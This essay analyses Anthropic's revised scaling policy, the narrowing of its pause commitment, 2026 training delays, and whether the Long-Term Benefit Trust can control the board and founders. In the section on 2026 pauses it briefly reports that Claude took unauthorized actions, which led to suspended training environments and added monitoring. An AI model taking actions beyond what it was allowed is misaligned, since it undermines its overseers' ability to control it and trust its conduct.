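Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry differs greatly from its own plan for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that any company with such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a top-tier state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. This would probably require internal controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic's own plan is mostly a set of tasks rather than a safety standard to meet. It includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of the company's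 AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, better red-teaming and public reports.

Anthropic justifies the separation as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. The world might then be more dangerous than if none had paused. Anthropic admits this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

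The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how others would respond to a pause. If a pause persuaded governments or competitors to act, it could reduce the total risk even though Anthropic fell behind. Critics also feared that by endorsing the logic of a race, the company would make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

Appendix A contains what remains of the pause commitment. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

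- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall protection.
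- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these rules requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with even one careless competitor. A promise to pause would be hardest to keep in such a race, and this is probably the case that most worried the policy's early readers. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack enough information to know whether a rule applies. In version 3.1 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

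In return, outsiders get more information. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its released models and some internal ones. The report must estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If the report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from everyone else's, the board and the Trust must approve it. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

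The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find more substantial jailbreaks internally than all participants in its jailbreak bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. So public goals can produce results without a threat to stop training, although Anthropic chose this goal and judged its own success.

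### Whether Anthropic had always reserved the right to change

Karnofsky argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He said the original RSP idea was meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out rules that governments might later adopt, and build agreement about the risks, and that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

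He cited the jailbreak defences as an example of the policy working. Researchers prioritised Anthropic's classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them, and many departments had to cooperate to deploy them. He doubted that the company would have achieved the same protection without something like the RSP, though he was unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

People generally understood ASL-4, by contrast, to require protection against state-backed theft. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would probably be counterproductive, because there may be a long period when a company can't show that its models are safe or convince anyone that they are dangerous. More than nine months after activating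 ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk it was guarding against was high, and a company that paused on evidence like this might seem to be raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky also thought the old rules put distorting pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. That is a good reason to change a badly designed rule. Sceptics had feared such pressure, since a promise to pause is useful only if the company can judge its models honestly when the result could require a pause.

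Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the old policy was obviously unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said the company should still be held accountable for breaking a promise. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some, he said, told him they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it. He added that Karnofsky had consistently described a weaker commitment.

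When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied in writing that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold. After version 3.0, Hubinger said he had meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. His words can be read that way, but they would not then have reassured someone who wanted to know whether the company would actually stop.

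Version 1.0 supports Karnofsky on procedure, since it includes an update process and Anthropic warned that it would probably amend its testing rules. But it does not support his claim that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments because of ordinary competition. The emergency clause was far narrower, and the broader exception came only with the second version. A careful reader in 2023 could have known that the promise was revocable, but had good reason to think that less careful competitors would not lead Anthropic to revoke it.

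### Pauses in 2026

Anthropic slowed down several times after ending the unconditional commitment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. Meanwhile, the company added monitoring and strengthened the isolated environments in which its models run. Most of the training had resumed by September, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for review or better monitoring.

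On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its threshold for automated AI research, though the company was uncertain. The next day it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. As Zinner explained in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Under version 3.4 of the policy, reaching the threshold does not in itself require a pause. If Karnofsky was right about the old security requirements, a similar finding under the second version would probably have forced Anthropic to choose between a long pause and a hurried rewrite of the policy.

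Later that month, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

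The six-week delay is evidence that Anthropic will accept some delay without a binding rule, and for much the same reason that version 1.0 would have required a delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought meeting the old security standard might take, and Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. The delay does not resolve Greenblatt's earlier doubt that the company would wait until its safeguards were sufficient.

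## Whether the Trust could control the board

Anthropic's leaders decide when a pause is over, and the board can overrule or replace them. The Trust's influence over the board depends on how easily someone could take away the Trust's powers and on whether the trustees would use them.

### How the Trust gets its power

The Trust owns a special class of Anthropic shares, Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The directors can dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees thought the company was acting recklessly, they could not order it to stop training a model, but they could elect directors who would give that order or appoint a chief executive who would.

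*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the Trust as a Delaware purpose trust. A purpose trust serves a stated aim, whereas an ordinary trust manages property for particular people, such as someone's grandchildren. The Trust's aim, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Class T stock has very little financial value, so the trustees would not get rich from Anthropic's success.

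The Trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three. The last step was due by 24 May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and the Trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024. Anthropic wanted a gradual start so that it could correct mistakes in an experimental structure, and because it thought young companies often work best with few people to satisfy.

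Anthropic justified the Trust with an argument about externalities, the harms and benefits of a deal for people who did not agree to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but people who live downwind of its factory cannot. Anthropic expected AI to have unprecedentedly large externalities, and thought laws and social norms had not yet adapted. It did not want the Trust to interfere in everyday business, but it did want the Trust to make sure, for example, that leaders had reason to secure their models against theft by states, even if a rival got to market first.

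This is a good argument against leaving all control with investors. It doesn't show that five trustees will represent the public well, since the public doesn't elect or remove them. The company chose the first five, and the sitting trustees choose their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive, so the people the trustees supervise have a say in choosing them.

The trustees also get advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

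According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees could amend the arrangement with the stockholders' agreement or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors' agreement. Under the failsafe provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages in their announcements.

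### What readers asked in 2023

One commenter was confused that Anthropic emphasised the Trust more than the board. They asked whether the Trust had any hard powers beyond electing directors, and how it could lose them. They tentatively believed that the Trust was good governance, but mostly because they trusted Anthropic and thought some of the trustees would have refused to join a sham.

Another participant replied that the Trust's formal power "comes entirely from" electing a majority of the board. They thought the failsafe was a reasonable compromise, but knew of no public information about the size of the supermajority or other ways to weaken the Trust. The reply was essentially right. The Trust's right to advance notice gives it time to act, but only through its directors.

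A different reader called the trustees' one-year terms "shockingly short". Someone replied that one year is typical for board-style positions and that members often serve much longer because they can be re-elected. Anthropic's lawyers said the short terms were also meant to make the trustees reassess one another frequently. Short terms would be more worrying if the company, rather than the trustees, decided who was reappointed.

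The sharpest objection was about who the trustees were. A commenter was surprised to see people from the network around Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close links to effective altruism, "taking all of the powerful roles", and listed the connections:

- Jason Matheny had started an organisation with more than $40 million of Open Philanthropy's money.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that had received more than $100 million from it over seven years.
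- Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew.
- Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy since 2012 and was married to Ajeya Cotra, who led its AI funding.
- Zach Robinson had worked there for three years, more than half of them as chief of staff.

The commenter also reminded readers that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. No one in the thread replied to the comment.

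None of these ties gave a trustee a financial stake in Anthropic, and people from this network were more likely than most to take AI catastrophe seriously. But the Trust was supposed to be independent of management as well as investors. Five people from one professional circle, with a family link to the company's leaders, were likely to share their assumptions and might have found it awkward to dismiss those leaders.

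### Whether stockholders could overrule the Trust

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the site AI Lab Watch, discussed the failsafe in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that nobody could judge the Trust without knowing the size of the required supermajority and who held the votes. He said Amazon and Google might own enough shares to make a supermajority easy to reach. Stockholders might never need to use the failsafe, because trustees who knew about it would avoid provoking them. He saw little reason for Anthropic to keep the Trust Agreement, the document that governs the Trust, secret unless the details looked bad.

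One reader thought calling the Trust "powerless" was a huge overstatement. This reader would call it powerless only if investors could easily stop it from overriding their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another participant brought up OpenAI, whose board had the formal power to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within days of dismissing him in November 2023. The first reader thought the dismissal could have worked under slightly different circumstances, so its failure did not prove that the board had no real power.

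A more innocent possibility was that the Trust was strong, and Anthropic was secretive because it did not want investors to worry about an OpenAI-style crisis. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the company sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence. He reported that Hatfield-Dodds had told him to expect more information about Anthropic's governance.

Stein-Perlman then obtained the company's certificate of incorporation, the charter that sets out the rights of each class of shares, from the State of Delaware. In *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* he quoted the votes needed to amend the parts about the Trust. Stockholders could use either of two routes:

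| Period | Separate votes, all required | Single vote |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of all voting power |
| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | 85% of all voting power |

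Preferred stock is the kind investors bought in funding rounds, and Series A was an early round. The Trust's shares did not count towards the single vote. Outside investors therefore could not use the first route without the founders. They could use the second only if the founders and anyone who sided with them held no more than 25% of the votes, a limit later lowered to 15%.

An amendment also needed the support of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, this meant four directors, so any two directors elected by the Trust could block it. The Trust had the right to elect two from July 2024. A single Trust appointee could not block an amendment alone, so empty seats were a weakness, although the trustees could presumably have filled them quickly.

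Stein-Perlman found no major problems and, after looking further into who owned what, tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". He still wanted to see the Trust Agreement, partly because of a clause that had sounded like a way to subvert the Trust. It lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the Trust. Someone later told him that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its rules. That seems the likelier reading, since somebody has to be able to take trustees to court if they break the rules, and a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do it. But this still leaves enforcement with the company and its investors, who have little reason to sue trustees for being too lenient.

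The certificate did not settle how the failsafe worked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the version in force in early October 2026 and found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the Trust. Those stockholders could convert Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. From this, loops inferred that any way to dissolve the Trust without its consent must be in the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had still not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the Trust could appoint.

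### Whether the trustees would use their power

Greenblatt's doubts about the Trust mostly concerned its behaviour. When he reviewed the post around the end of 2024, the Trust could elect three of the five directors but had elected only one, Jay Kreps. Anthropic had planned for that seat to be filled in autumn 2023, but did not announce his election until May 2024. The Trust had also not replaced Matheny and Christiano after they left, and none of the three remaining trustees had technical expertise in AI. Greenblatt thought they seemed altruistic and would be thoughtful about sharing AI's benefits widely, but he distinguished this from the ability to judge Anthropic's safety decisions.

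He was also troubled by a *Time* article that drew on remarks by Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel. Israel had pointed out that the Trust's directors owe stockholders the same legal duties as other directors do. The article concluded that these directors probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done. If so, the Trust's main power would matter little, because a board that cannot dismiss the chief executive has hardly any other way to force a change.

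Greenblatt thought this probably misstated the law. In his view, a public benefit corporation's board could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if it openly expected stockholders to lose a lot of money. The board would have to show that it had considered their interests through a reasonable process and decided that the public interest outweighed them.

The duty to balance the two supports him. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner, because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that situation, but it only permits directors to put the public first. Other experts told Ortutay that Anthropic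 has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society.

Greenblatt suggested several remedies. Anthropic's leaders could tell employees when the board should dismiss the chief executive, and promise not to fight such a decision. The Trust could have its own source of information inside the company, ideally an independent-minded safety expert on the Trust's payroll. More ambitiously, it could add two trustees with technical expertise, hire its own lawyers and safety staff, and fill its board seats with independent people who had their own views on AI safety.

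In a separate forum discussion in 2025, an Anthropic employee rejected a critic's claim that the company's leaders strongly controlled appointments to the board. The employee called it "simply false" because the Trust had the right to appoint a majority and could lose that right only with its own approval or through "extremely difficult" amendments. The Trust also received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. The employee saw the Trust as a backstop to keep the company committed to its mission as people and financial pressures changed, not as a day-to-day management group. For that reason, the employee thought it was fine to take a few months to find the right director.

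The critic accepted the legal point but doubted that the trustees would use their rights without deferring to management. The critic said the Trust had gone almost a year without using its right to choose a third director. Another participant answered that empty seats were weak evidence, because a board might have a list of emergency candidates and still prefer to wait for a good candidate who must first sell shares in a competitor.

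The employee and the critic agreed that the *Time* article gave the wrong impression. The employee objected that it confused duties with incentives, since all directors have the same duties but the Trust's appointees are likely to have a very different financial stake from the chief executive's. The critic complained that Anthropic had apparently sought the article to reassure investors and then left the error uncorrected. This complaint is fair, because a board's power depends partly on whether people expect it to act. Telling investors that a dramatic dismissal could never happen would make one harder to carry out.

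Both sides described the Trust accurately. It had strong formal rights, but there was little public evidence that it had used them to challenge management. A backstop should rarely need to intervene, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it would work when needed. The trustees' expertise is easier to judge, and the critics had the better case on that point.

### The trustees and directors in 2026

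In October 2026, Shah, the Trust's chair, was the only one of the five original trustees still serving. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs. The old complaint about Open Philanthropy is therefore much weaker. The complaint about AI expertise has weakened less, though Stubbs does use AI tools in his research.

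The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic (2026) had announced his appointment as a trustee in January. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly in that role. But if trustees can move straight into senior jobs at the company, their lack of a financial stake protects their independence less than it seems to.

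The board had grown to seven directors. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Trust had held the right to elect four directors since February. By loops's count, it had three in place in early October: Reed Hastings (co-founder of Netflix), Chris Liddell (a former Trump White House official) and Vas Narasimhan (chief executive of the drug company Novartis). Kreps had resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him.

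This vacancy mattered more than the earlier ones. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The board could split three to three, and the chief executive would then cast the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust had gained the right to a majority nearly two years earlier but did not have one in practice.

### The founders' share

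Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic (2026) priced them at $83 each on 18 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote |
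| T | The Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on "certain limited matters" |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders can choose all three if they agree. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders cannot use their votes to elect or remove the Trust's four directors. However, Zinner notes that one of those four seats requires additional approval. If someone outside the Trust can freely withhold that approval, the Trust can choose only three directors on its own, short of a majority.

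Stein-Perlman worried that Amazon and Google might help overrule the Trust. Both now hold shares without general votes, and the founders can outvote all public investors combined. Investors are therefore much less of a threat to the Trust than they seemed in 2024, but the founders, who run the company the Trust is supposed to supervise, are a greater one.

Their influence also extends to appointments. Because the Trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and do not require an independent nominating committee. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, but they still make the decision themselves, by majority vote.

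Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees joined them. This fits the share structure, because the founders' 50.1% does not apply to the Trust's seats, while Class E stock gives employees a vote on special matters, and overriding the Trust is an obvious candidate. Such an arrangement would differ significantly from the 2024 certificate, under which the founders needed either the consent of preferred stockholders or a very large majority of all votes. The Trust's remaining protection would depend on the majority required among employees.

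Employees could be an obstacle to abolishing the Trust. The employee who defended it in 2025 had listed its abolition without a good replacement as a reason to resign. But the critic in that exchange thought staff loyalty was a major source of Dario Amodei's power. In a dispute between Amodei and the trustees, many employees would probably know and trust him far better. An employee vote would therefore protect the Trust best if the founders had already lost their staff's confidence.

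Class T stock has no expiry date, but the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, though he thinks it still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The Trust may therefore become most powerful after its designers have left, which could be long after the AI decisions that worried its first critics.
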